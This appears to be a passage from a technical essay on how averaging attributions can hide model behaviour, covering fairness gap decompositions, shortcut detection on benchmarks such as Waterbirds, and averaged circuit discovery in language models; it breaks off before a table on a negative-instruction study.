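Contributions that add up to the gap can also cancel. Suppose a lender gives 20 points for a steady job and 10 for savings, with no interaction. Of the men, 80% have a job and 10% have savings. Of the women, 50% have a job and 70% have savings. The contributions to the gap between men and women are

job: 20 × (0.8 − 0.5) = +6

savings: 10 × (0.1 − 0.7) = −6

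and both sexes average 17 points. An audit of average scores finds no gap. But if having a job is unrelated to having savings within each sex, men with savings average 26 points and women with savings 20, while men without savings average 16 and women without savings 10. Women are 6 points behind in both comparisons.

After Begley and colleagues corrected their census model to remove the gap, contributions from sex and relationship almost perfectly offset those from marital status and other features. The model still used features that favour men, but it had learned to compensate for them, partly by using sex itself. This compensation is correct only on average, so particular groups of women, such as married or unmarried women, could still be better or worse off than comparable men.

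Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026) point out in *Shapley meets Rawls* that a feature can contribute unequally to two groups even when the total gap between them is zero. They apply this idea to equal opportunity, a definition of fairness that requires the model to identify the same share of actual high earners among men and women. Their method splits the overall true positive rate between the two sexes, then splits each sex's part among the features. It also tests each difference statistically.

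They trained a combination of five classifiers on four features from the census data. They divided all rates in their results by 0.5, the rate of a coin toss, so a difference of 0.482 between the sexes means 24.1 percentage points. The table gives their Shapley results, and the last column shows the differences after a standard correction for unfairness.

| Feature | Men | Women | Difference | Difference after correction |
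|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.424 | −0.006 | +0.430 | +0.018 |
| Years of education | 0.181 | 0.114 | +0.067 | +0.001 |
| Weekly working hours | 0.257 | −0.023 | +0.281 | +0.008 |
| Marital status | 0.185 | 0.481 | −0.296 | +0.019 |
| Total | 1.047 | 0.565 | +0.482 | +0.047 |

Age and working hours together account for more than the whole gap, and marital status partly offsets them. Someone who saw only the total would underestimate how differently the model uses age for men and women. Removing marital status, a well-known stand-in for gender, from the model might widen the gap.

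The separate columns for men and women matter when choosing a remedy, because the difference column alone cannot show whether a feature helps both groups or helps one and harms the other. Education helps the model identify high earners of both sexes, but slightly more for men. Relying on it less would probably narrow the gap by making the model worse for everyone. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues contrast this with a feature that helps men and harms women, where relying on it less would improve the result for women.

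After the correction, neither the remaining total nor any single difference is statistically distinguishable from zero. Unlike the model that Begley and colleagues corrected, this model has no large opposite contributions behind its small gap. But the correction made it worse at identifying high-earning men. Based on the numbers of male and female high earners in the test data, the share of high earners it identified fell from about 84% to 69% for men and rose from about 60% to 66% for women.

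The size of each contribution also depends on how the method shares credit. The researchers repeated the analysis with four alternatives to the Shapley value. Age widened the gap under all five rules. Marital status offset the gap by 0.296 under the Shapley value but by only 0.019 under the Solidarity value, which was not significant. Education widened the gap under some rules and narrowed it under others. The researchers settle such disagreements by majority vote among the rules, which is practical but not a strong argument, because several of the rules are closely related and one is the average of two others.

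A feature's contribution to a gap is a difference between two averages, so it can hide opposite effects within each group. In the earlier university example, the test score contributed −1.1 to the difference between women and men, although women were ahead by 0.1 in both departments. An auditor who attributes a gap still has to check whether the same pattern appears within departments, age groups or other relevant subgroups.

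Equal averages can also hide different mechanisms. Groups A and B in the worked model have the same average output, so this kind of audit correctly reports no gap. It compares the groups' average scores and doesn't test whether the model uses the same rule for both.

### Plotting the gap along a feature

Giannopoulos, Sacharidis and colleagues (2023), in *FALE*, adapted the accumulated local effects curve to plot a fairness gap instead of an average prediction. Their method moves people across each interval of a feature such as age, as ALE does, but records how the gap between men and women changes:

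change in interval k = gap at the upper edge − gap at the lower edge

Bars beneath the curve show how many men and women are in each interval, so the auditor can see when a result depends on few people.

In an example with the Adult data, the model predicted a high income more often for men than for women, with an overall gap of 0.177. The gap was slightly below this for young people and well above it for middle-aged people, so the overall figure understates the gap at the ages when incomes tend to be highest.

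Giannopoulos and colleagues propose the plot as a quick first step, and it has two weaknesses if used for more than that. In their example, the gap is an absolute value, so a model that favoured men at 30 and women at 60 by the same amount would appear equally unfair at both ages, and the plot would not show that the direction had changed. The curve also adds up only the effects of changing age and leaves out other differences between 30-year-olds and 60-year-olds, so its height is not the actual gap at a given age. An auditor can avoid both problems by calculating the signed gap for each age group directly.

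These audits all use tables with a column for each protected trait. Chang and colleagues note that defining such traits in advance is harder for text and images. A sentence may mention a person's sex, imply it through a name or omit it, so someone auditing a language model must decide which examples belong to which group before averaging their attributions.

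## What do spurious-correlation benchmarks show?

In spurious-correlation benchmarks, a shortcut such as the background of a photograph predicts the label for most images but fails for a small minority. Researchers know the shortcut and the group of every image, so they can check whether a summary of attributions reveals what the model does. This is harder with other image datasets, which often lack group labels, and auditors may not know which shortcuts a model could have learned.

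### The four groups in Waterbirds

Waterbirds, a widely used benchmark introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), tests whether a model can tell waterbirds, such as gulls and puffins, from landbirds. Its creators cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or forest. In the training images, 95% of the birds have a background that matches their type, so a model can do well by relying mostly on the background. Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024), in *ExMap*, list the number of images in each group:

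| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Total | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

Waterbirds on land make up 56 of the 4,795 training examples, so their weight in an average over the training set is 1.2%. Their weight is 25% when each group counts equally, about 21 times as much. If the background receives 80% of the attribution for waterbirds on land and 20% for every other group, its average share is 20.7% over the training set, 26.6% over the test set and 35% with equal group weights.

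Weighting the groups equally can also hide the shortcut if the attributions have signs. Suppose the bird always adds 1 point to the score for the correct class, while the background adds 1.5 points if it matches and subtracts 1.5 if it doesn't. The model then classifies every matching image correctly and all the others incorrectly. The background's mean signed attribution is +1.35 over the training set, which suggests that the background nearly always helps. With equal group weights, the mean is zero, which suggests that the model doesn't use the background. The mean absolute attribution is 1.5 in every group.

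Unlike the worked model, this model applies the same rule to everyone. The minority groups matter because the rule fails there.

### Worst-group accuracy

To find such failures, researchers calculate the accuracy in each group separately and report the lowest:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of (correct predictions in g / images in g)

Chakraborty and colleagues report that a model with ordinary training averages 98.1% accuracy on Waterbirds but has a worst-group accuracy of 76.8%. That average must have been weighted by the groups' shares of the training set, because 76.8% accuracy in even one of the test set's smallest groups would mean 149 errors, enough to bring the plain test average below 97.5%.

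Worst-group accuracy is an average over a group, so it can hide how a model does on smaller groups within it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests this by changing the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy dropped notably for most existing methods. It fell by about 34.7% for one of the methods that did best on the original data.

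### Summarising heatmaps

Attributions for an image usually form a heatmap, with one score per pixel. A common method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), works backwards through the network from the model's output to the pixels. Each unit divides its score among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions, so the pixel scores add up to the output.

Averaging heatmaps pixel by pixel rarely makes sense, because the same pixel may show a wing in one photograph and the sky in another. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with pictures of ships, in which individual heatmaps highlight the wheelhouse, the sails or the bow, depending on the ship, but their average highlights only the centre of the image.

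If the outline of the object is known, as it is in Waterbirds, an analyst can instead calculate

background share = (sum of |scores| on background pixels) / (sum of |scores| on all pixels)

for each image and average the shares within each group. A large background may get a large share simply because it has more pixels. Lapuschkin and colleagues avoid this problem in a study of a model that plays the video game Breakout. They divide the mean score of an object's pixels by the mean score of all pixels, so a value above 1 means that the object matters more than its size would suggest.

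Both measures require the analyst to choose a region in advance, so they can confirm that a model relies on the background but won't reveal a shortcut in a region nobody chose to measure.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations can reveal such shortcuts. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. To check that a model had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to images from other classes. They counted the model as relying on the shortcut if it then switched to the shortcut's class more than 85% of the time. Normal models had to switch less than 10% of the time.

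They tested four kinds of heatmap and two other types of explanation. One of those two, TCAV, measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user specifies. The other lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

On hand X-rays with the tag, the heatmaps correctly highlighted it. Their similarity to an ideal heatmap was between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 means identical. But the heatmaps also tended to highlight the tag when the model didn't use it. All the methods did poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

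To imitate a user who doesn't suspect the tag, the researchers compared heatmaps from shortcut models and normal models on images without the tag. The similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42 for three heatmap methods and between 0.64 and 0.75 for the fourth. They concluded that the heatmaps would not alert a user to the problem. These numbers alone are weak evidence for that, because by the researchers' own rule of thumb a similarity below 0.4 is weak. The heatmaps clearly differed, but two normal models might differ just as much.

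The user study is more convincing. The researchers asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For models that relied on a shortcut, the median ratings were:

| Explanation | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

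Explanations made people more cautious, but only those who used TCAV and had been warned about shortcuts rejected the models. The influential images don't seem to have helped people tell good models from bad, because people who saw them also gave normal models a median rating of 3.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations can contain evidence that people don't see. For each shortcut, they used simple pictures of shapes to train 100 models that used the shortcut and 100 that didn't. They then trained a classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to predict whether a model used the shortcut, and tested it on the other 30 of each kind, where guessing would be right half of the time.

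With heatmaps, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one dataset and at least 98% on the other. On the second dataset, it was almost as accurate for images that neither contained the shortcut nor belonged to the shortcut's class, although the heatmaps for those images had no obvious visible sign of a problem.

This is only a partial answer to Adebayo and colleagues. The classifier had learned from many models with the same shortcut, so it didn't have to discover an unknown one. An auditor usually has one model and no examples of others with the same shortcut. But the result shows that a heatmap that looks normal can still contain information about a shortcut.

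None of these failures came from averaging, because participants and classifiers worked with explanations of individual predictions. If individual heatmaps don't reveal a blurred background, a better way to combine them is unlikely to help. Aggregation is at fault when individual heatmaps show the shortcut but the summary hides it. A benchmark lets researchers tell these two cases apart by checking heatmaps from the minority group one at a time. An unrepresentative sample can cause a third problem, because even a perfect heatmap can't highlight the hospital tag if no image in the sample contains it.

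### One mean over 4,097 images

Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, measure shortcuts without heatmaps. They start with a bird classifier and a second classifier that recognises water backgrounds. For each image, they do the following:

1. An autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, turns the image into a short list of numbers.
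2. The software shifts these numbers in the direction that lowers the bird classifier's score for "waterbird".
3. The autoencoder turns the new numbers back into an image.
4. Both classifiers score the rebuilt image before and after the shift.

The result is

relative change = (change in the water score) / (change in the waterbird score)

A value near 1 means that removing what the bird classifier relies on also removes what the water classifier relies on. A value near 0 suggests that they use different features. The researchers averaged this over 4,097 Waterbirds test images for three models:

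| Training method | Mean relative change, water | Mean relative change, land | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.35 | −0.36 | 0.69 |
| Group DRO | 0.25 | −0.22 | 0.92 |
| Just Train Twice | 0.42 | −0.43 | 0.65 |

Group DRO trains a model to do well on whichever group currently has the highest error. Just Train Twice trains a first model, then gives extra weight to the images it got wrong. The means are useful for comparing the models, since the model with the least overlap with the background classifiers also classifies birds best.

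But the means can't show where the model relies on the background. A mean of 0.35 could come from 0.35 on every image, or from 1 on 35% of images and 0 on the rest. The researchers don't report the four groups separately. If they used the standard test set, waterbirds on land make up at most 642 of the 4,097 images, or 16%. If the baseline's mean for this group was also 0.35, a method that reduced it to zero and changed nothing else would lower the overall mean by only about 0.05.

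In a similar study of face classifiers, the mean relative change between "male" and "big nose" was low, although the labels were strongly correlated. Cohen and colleagues take this as evidence that the classifier does not use the correlation. That may be right, but opposite effects on different faces could also have cancelled out in the mean.

The researchers recognise that shortcuts may affect only a few images, and they use the averages to choose which classifiers to examine on individual faces. In one of two examples, lowering the score for "pointy nose" also lowered the score for "smiling", but in the other it did not. Reporting one mean per group would be an easy improvement for Waterbirds because the labels already exist.

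### Clustering heatmaps

When there are no labels, an analyst can group similar heatmaps and then summarise each group. Lapuschkin and colleagues call their version spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of interest, for example all the pictures that show horses.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, which speeds up the comparison and reduces noise.
3. Connect each heatmap to its nearest neighbours, with stronger connections between more similar ones.
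4. Use the connections to find groups of heatmaps that are closely linked to one another but not to the rest.
5. Inspect examples from each group.

The fourth step is spectral clustering. One common way to measure the similarity of two neighbouring heatmaps h_i and h_j is

s_ij = exp( −‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ² )

where σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. Let S be the table of these similarities and D the diagonal matrix of its row totals. The method then computes the eigenvalues of L = I − D⁻¹S. If the heatmaps formed four completely separate groups, exactly four eigenvalues would be zero. In real data, a large gap after the first four small eigenvalues suggests four groups.

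Lapuschkin and colleagues applied this to an image classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. They found four patterns in the heatmaps for horses. One highlighted the horse and rider, and another the hurdles and other riding equipment. The remaining two highlighted a source tag at the edge of the picture, one in portrait images and the other in landscape images. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

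The method also revealed a shortcut the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps by hand. A neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding the software had added to make images square. In aeroplane images, this padding was usually plain blue sky.

One mechanism can produce several clusters, as with the two clusters for the source tag. Similarly, in the worked model, clustering could separate people in group A by their value of x1 before it separated A from B. With a whole-population background sample, the attributions of two people in A who differ only in x1 are 1.85 apart, while those of two people with the same inputs, one in A and one in B, are only 1.25 apart. Taking absolute values before clustering solves this, because everyone within a group then has identical attributions.

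Clustering heatmaps first may make pixel-by-pixel averaging useful again. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) groups heatmaps of brain scans, then averages the heatmaps in each group. Such averaging suits scans better than photographs because the same part of the brain can be lined up across patients. Researchers have also tried clustering scores for parts of a language model's circuits.

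### Using clusters as group labels

ExMap, the method from Chakraborty and colleagues, uses clusters to correct a model as well as to inspect it. It computes LRP heatmaps for the validation images, clusters them, and treats each combination of a cluster and a class, such as "cluster 2, waterbird", as a group. Methods that normally require true group labels can use these groups instead.

The main tests use deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only the network's last layer on an equal number of images from each group. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent on five benchmarks. GEORGE is an earlier method that clusters the network's internal activations instead of heatmaps.

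| Method | True group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | Digits | Cars, background | Cars, object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 76.8 | 41.1 | 39.6 | 55.6 | 50.8 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4 | 88.9 | – | – | – |
| DFR | Validation | 92.1 | 86.9 | 74.2 | 77.5 | 84.7 |
| GEORGE with DFR | None | 91.7 | 83.3 | 71.7 | 69.1 | 76.9 |
| ExMap with DFR | None | 92.5 | 84.4 | 72.5 | 71.4 | 79.2 |

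In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the model predicts whether someone is blond and can use gender as a shortcut. In the digits benchmark, colour matches the class for 99% of images. The last two columns come from pictures of cars, where the shortcut is either the background or a nearby object.

ExMap gets most of the benefit of true labels without using any, but its results on Waterbirds are weak evidence that its clusters are accurate. In the validation set, half of each type of bird appears on each background, so the background no longer predicts the type. Retraining the last layer on these images could reduce the model's reliance on the background even if the clusters were random. This may explain why DFR gives nearly the same result with true labels, ExMap's clusters and GEORGE's clusters.

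CelebA and the digits are harder tests because their validation sets still contain the spurious correlation. Blond men make up only 0.9% of the CelebA validation set, and the smallest group of digits is 45 images out of 10,000. On both, ExMap comes within three percentage points of DFR with true labels. The gap is larger for the cars, about six points in each case. Using heatmaps instead of internal activations adds between 0.8 and 2.3 points across the five benchmarks, a small gain compared with the gain from having groups at all.

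A model can also have high worst-group accuracy while still using the shortcut. When Chakraborty and colleagues removed the backgrounds from the Waterbirds test images, average accuracy fell by 17.5 points for ExMap, 29.9 for DFR with true labels, and 53.9 for ordinary training. Some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar blank backgrounds.

Clusters may have an advantage over labels when there are several shortcuts and the labels cover only one. In a version of the cars benchmark where the background and an object are both shortcuts, an unusual object lowered an ordinary model's accuracy by 14.2 points. After retraining with true labels for the background only, the drop was 29.2 points, because the model relied more on the object. After retraining with ExMap's clusters instead, the drop was 9.9 points.

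### Groups of ten images

Clustering is much less reliable when the minority group has only a few images. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy mainly on datasets of 1,000 images with ten in each minority group, but also on a medical dataset of ovarian follicles with larger groups. The last column shows how many of the images that SpRAy assigned to a minority group had the correct shortcut label.

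| Task | Shortcut | True size of minority groups | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 10 and 10 | 100% and 82% |
| Smiling or not | How solid a watermark is | 10 and 10 | 20% and 58% |
| Cancer in tissue, uneven version | Hospital's colour tint | 10 | 82% |
| Blond or not | Gender | 10 and 10 | No usable clusters |
| Stage of ovarian follicle | Follicle size | 125 and 114 | 76% and 63% |

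To get even these results, the researchers had to draw the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots, because automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels. They also tried many settings and knew which shortcut they were looking for. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could have found the same groups.

Some clusters reflected other features. A few tissue images had a black bar across them, and these stood out more than the colour tint did. The portraits in the blond task often clustered by background colour instead of gender. These clusters may show real shortcuts that the researchers had not planned, but they would be misleading as labels for gender.

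The contrast with ExMap on the blond task is striking, but the two tests differ. ExMap's validation set had 182 blond men, and its network was larger and already trained on millions of other photographs. Chakraborty and colleagues mainly measured accuracy after retraining, which can improve even when the clusters are imperfect, whereas Delzer and Bender compared the clusters directly with the true groups. The digit results suggest that a group's very small share of the images is not necessarily a problem, since the smallest group there was under 0.5%. Clustering is probably harder with only ten varied examples and a complicated shortcut.

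How well clustering works also depends on which layer's attributions researchers use. *Ensuring medical AI safety* notes that clustering pixel heatmaps works only for shortcuts confined to a clear part of the image, such as a watermark. For a shortcut that covers the whole image, such as a colour tint, researchers can instead cluster attributions to the network's internal units. Delzer and Bender found that a middle layer worked best for background brightness and one of the last layers for more complex shortcuts. They had to find the right layer by trial and error.

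In six of Delzer and Bender's nine tests, the best correction was a method that doesn't use group labels, even though the methods that needed them had the true ones. This method alters images so that the model's answer changes, and an expert then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the altered image is added to the training data with its original label. On the smiling task with ten images in each minority group, this raised the equal-weight average accuracy from 51.3% to 79.6%. Group DRO reached 56.3% with true labels and 59.6% with SpRAy's much less accurate ones. They attribute such odd results to choosing the final model with a validation set that had only two images from each minority group.

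The expert in these tests was a second model trained on balanced data, so a person might do worse. The method also requires the expert to judge altered images instead of finding groups, which is easy for smiles but may be hard for tissue samples. All of these corrections were for classifiers that choose between two labels. Vision-language models answer in free text, so they have no fixed set of classes to combine with the clusters, and ExMap's substitute groups would have to be defined differently for them.

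## Does averaging over prompts hide mechanisms inside language models?

Researchers who study language models usually look for one circuit per task. They collect a few hundred prompts that call for the same skill, such as adding two numbers, and average over them to find the parts of the model responsible for it. If the model handles some of these prompts in one way and the rest in another, the procedure still returns a single circuit, and the usual test of that circuit may not reveal that the model uses two methods.

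### How researchers find and test a circuit

Researchers represent the model as a graph. Its nodes are mainly attention heads, which move information between words, and feed-forward blocks, which process each word separately. An edge connects a node to a later one that uses its output. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, and the larger Llama-3.1-8B has about a million. To score an edge on a prompt, researchers replace its activations with those from a counterfactual prompt, which has a different correct answer, and measure the change in the model's output. Faster methods estimate this change from gradients. The standard procedure is to score every edge on every prompt, average the scores over the prompts and keep the top edges.

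To test the circuit, researchers disable everything outside it and measure how much of the model's behaviour remains on new prompts. The result is the circuit's faithfulness:

faithfulness = [ m(circuit) − m(nothing) ] / [ m(full model) − m(nothing) ]

Here m is the average lead, in logits, of the correct answer over the counterfactual one. For m(nothing), every edge carries activations from the counterfactual prompt. If the lead is 6 logits with the full model, −4 with nothing and 4 with the circuit, faithfulness is 8/10, or 0.8. Researchers generally add edges until faithfulness is at least 0.8. The score exceeds 1 if the circuit gives a larger lead than the full model, and it is negative if the circuit gives a smaller lead than m(nothing).

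The procedure averages over prompts twice, once to choose the edges and once to test them. In the worked model, both averages can hide what the model does on group B. Suppose each of the three ordinary inputs is an edge, and all three are +1 in every prompt and −1 in every counterfactual prompt. The average scores are then 1.7 for x1, 0.8 for x2 and 0.4 for x3, so the procedure adds the edges to the circuit in that order.

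| Edges in the circuit | Faithfulness in A | Faithfulness in B | Overall faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.71 | −0.26 | 0.59 |
| x1, x2 | 1.00 | −0.05 | 0.86 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A researcher with a target of 0.8 would stop at two edges, where the circuit scores 0.86 but reproduces none of the model's behavior in B.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) cites work by Joseph Miller and colleagues showing that common measures of circuit quality can be fragile.

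### One circuit for two tasks

Rai and colleagues tested what happens when a dataset mixes two tasks, addition and entity binding. An entity-binding prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks what one of the boxes contains. They found one circuit using 600 addition prompts, another using 600 entity-binding prompts, and a third using 300 of each. Each circuit contained 5% of the edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

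| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither task's circuit works for the other task, which suggests that the model solves them differently. The circuit from the mixture works for both, so someone who saw only its high scores could easily conclude that the model has one mechanism for both tasks.

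Judging by the edges, though, the average in this experiment merged the two mechanisms without losing either. Of the edges in the mixed circuit, 15% are shared with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the entity-binding circuit, and 28% with both. The remaining 2% are in neither. An edge that matters for one task and does nothing for the other keeps half its score in the average, which is still far more than most edges get. The top 5% of a million edges is 50,000, so there is room for the important edges of both tasks.

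The same thing happened in all ten combinations of model and task pair that the researchers tested with EAP-IG, their main gradient method, and in seven of the nine they tested with EAP, a cruder method. In one of the two exceptions, the circuit from the mixture of addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. Averaging lost a mechanism there, even though each task supplied half the prompts. The researchers conclude that merging is possible and that faithfulness may not reveal it, but they don't conclude that it happens in every mixture.

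They also varied the proportions in steps of ten percentage points. With EAP-IG on Llama, the mixed circuits did nearly as well on each task as that task's own circuit at every proportion between the extremes. GPT-2 Small needed a more even mixture. In one of its two tasks, Mary and John go somewhere, John gives something to someone, and the model has to complete the sentence with "Mary". When these sentences made up 30% of the prompts, the mixed circuit reached 88% of the faithfulness of the task's own circuit, and it caught up at 40%. The smallest share they tried was 10%, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to a mechanism that the model uses on one prompt in a hundred.

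### Different circuits for the same task

A single task may contain several mechanisms, which is a more realistic risk than accidentally mixing addition with questions about boxes. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the difficulty or the kind of names while keeping the task the same. For pairs of variants that differed in one respect, they tested each variant's circuit on the other's prompts.

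Scores vary with the choice of test prompts, so the researchers needed a threshold for failure. For each variant, they resampled its 200 test prompts many times and measured how much the same circuit's score differed between resamples. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer to another variant if it scored below that variant's own circuit by more than nearly all of these differences. The typical threshold was about 0.06.

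| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the gift | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Both circuits transferred in only 43 of the 136 pairs. But 101 of the pairs come from entity binding, so that group dominates the total. Among the other 35, both circuits transferred in 15, including every pair from repeated sequences. The results show that one task can contain several mechanisms, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how common this is.

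The 86 one-way results are hard to interpret. In one entity-binding variant, the question was always about the first of eight boxes, and in another, always about the last. On last-box prompts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's first-box circuit scored 0.27, compared with 0.93 for the last-box circuit. On first-box prompts, the last-box circuit scored 1.22, compared with 0.80 for the first-box circuit. The last-box mechanism may include the first-box one, or the two may simply overlap.

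The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. In three of them, one for each model tested, the prompts differed only in using labels like "Person X" instead of names like Mary. But some of the failures are narrow, and the smallest shortfall was 0.059, just above its threshold of 0.053. The thresholds also don't account for the choice of prompts used to find each circuit, and that choice can change the circuit considerably. Circuits found on two halves of the same variant's prompts share only 58% of their combined edges. The largest failures are more convincing. On Llama, the first-box and last-box circuits fell short on each other's prompts by 0.39 and 0.18, against a threshold of 0.12.

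### Grouping prompts before averaging

Rai and colleagues propose to group the prompts first and then find a separate circuit for each group. Their method does this without knowing which task or variant a prompt belongs to:

1. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total size of its attributions.
2. Record only which edges are in the set, then compress this list to 20 numbers.
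3. Cluster the prompts whose numbers are similar.
4. Run the ordinary procedure, including its averaging, within each cluster.

As a control, they split the same prompts at random into groups of the same sizes, because any two circuits found on different prompts will differ somewhat, and such differences can look meaningful.

On mixtures of whole tasks, the method produced seven clusters on GPT-2 Small, seven on Qwen and eleven on Llama, and every cluster contained prompts from a single task. Each cluster's circuit was faithful mainly on its own task, whereas the circuits from random groups were about equally faithful on all the tasks. These faithfulness results are better evidence than the sorting that the clusters reflect how the model works, because sums and sentences about boxes look so different that almost any method could separate them.

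The results within tasks are weaker. In all seven of the hardest pairs, the two variants ended up mostly in different clusters. In four of these pairs, the clusters' circuits clearly covered different variants, and in a fifth they did so partly. Circuits from random groups also separated the variants in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping.

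Even these results depended on setting the number of clusters to the number of variants, which someone with an unlabelled dataset would not know. When the researchers instead used a statistical rule to choose the number, they typically got ten clusters where there were only two or three variants.

Differences in wording alone did not always produce separate clusters. In the entity-binding task, every cluster contained an even mix of prompts with commas between the items and prompts with full stops, which suggests that the method does not simply sort prompts by appearance.

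The method has two limitations for finding groups like B. First, recording only which edges matter discards the signs of their effects, so prompts on which the same edges have opposite effects look identical. Rai and colleagues report similar results without this step, so an analyst who suspects opposite effects can leave it out. Second, the mixtures contained only about 600 prompts for finding circuits, divided evenly among the variants. A mechanism that the model used on 1% of them would have had six prompts, too few for a reliable circuit even if the clustering had found them.

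### Circuits for single prompts

Another way to avoid averaging is to find a circuit for each prompt and then compare them. Li and Subramani did this for six tasks on five models, with 1,000 prompts per task. For each prompt, they kept the 10% of components with the highest scores. They then defined a task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of its prompts' circuits.

When the components were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, the task's circuit typically covered 88.6% of a single prompt's circuit. When the feed-forward blocks were split into individual neurons, it covered only 3.9%. How well a task's circuit describes single prompts therefore depends heavily on how finely the researcher divides the model.

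The 88.6% is less reassuring than it seems because the same large components appear in the circuits of unrelated tasks. For circuits made of these components, disabling another task's circuit reduced accuracy almost as much as disabling the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. For circuits made of neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. Two prompts can therefore share most of their large components because the model relies on those components for unrelated tasks too.

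A rule that keeps only what appears in at least half of the prompts' circuits also excludes, by design, anything that appears only in a small group's circuits. In the worked model, the two most influential inputs are x1 and x2 for everyone in A, and x3 and x1 for everyone in B. The combined circuit contains x1 and x2. It covers all of each circuit in A and half of each circuit in B, which averages to 95%, but it leaves out x3, the most important input in B.

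The same component can also do different things on different prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) examines both which attention heads matter and what they receive. The method starts from a head that attends to a particular word and removes contributions from earlier components, largest first, until the head's attention to that word falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the signals that caused the head to attend there. Repeating this for the components that sent those signals traces a circuit back through the model, using a single run on a single prompt.

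The researchers applied this to the sentences about Mary and John, varying which name came first and using 15 different wordings. They clustered the circuits by how many signals each pair shared. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits formed two clusters, one for each order of the names, and the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they formed many smaller clusters based on wording. Splitting the prompts in advance would therefore have required a different split for each model.

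One attention head in GPT-2 Small, which copies the correct name to the output, was important for both name orders, but the signals it received pointed in partly opposite directions. When the correct name came second, earlier heads had marked it as the second item in a pair. When it came first, the head relied on more general cues about sentence structure. Averaging the head's importance over both orders would correctly rank it highly but hide this difference.

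These descriptions of the signals are tentative, because a language model both wrote them and judged whether they fit. By the researchers' criterion, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small had a description that fitted better than chance. Rai and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 Small provide some independent support for the split by name order. On sentences with the correct name second, the circuit for those sentences scored 0.85, while the circuit for sentences with the correct name first scored 0.52. On sentences with the correct name first, the two circuits' scores differed by only 0.04.

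Franco and colleagues summarise each cluster with the real circuit that is most similar to the others in it. Unlike an average, this circuit cannot combine parts that never occur together on any prompt. But it represents a small group only if that group has its own cluster.

### An instruction that works in opposite directions

The same effect inside a language model can have opposite signs on different prompts. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) studied what happens when a user tells a model not to use a certain word. Each of 2,500 prompts asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for a one-word answer but forbade the most natural one, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. The model complied on 1,876 prompts and gave the forbidden word on 624.

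To locate the instruction's effect, Rana used activation patching on 250 of the prompts. The model had complied on half of them and failed on the other half. Rana ran the model with the instruction but replaced the activations after one layer, at the position where the answer begins, with those from a run without the instruction. If the original activations helped suppress the forbidden word, replacing them should raise the word's probability.

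In the first 18 of the model's 28 layers, the replacement had almost no effect. In the later layers, it raised the forbidden word's probability where the model had complied and lowered it where the model had failed. The table shows the average changes for two layers, numbered from 0. The last column pools the two groups, assuming three successes for every failure, as in the full set of prompts.

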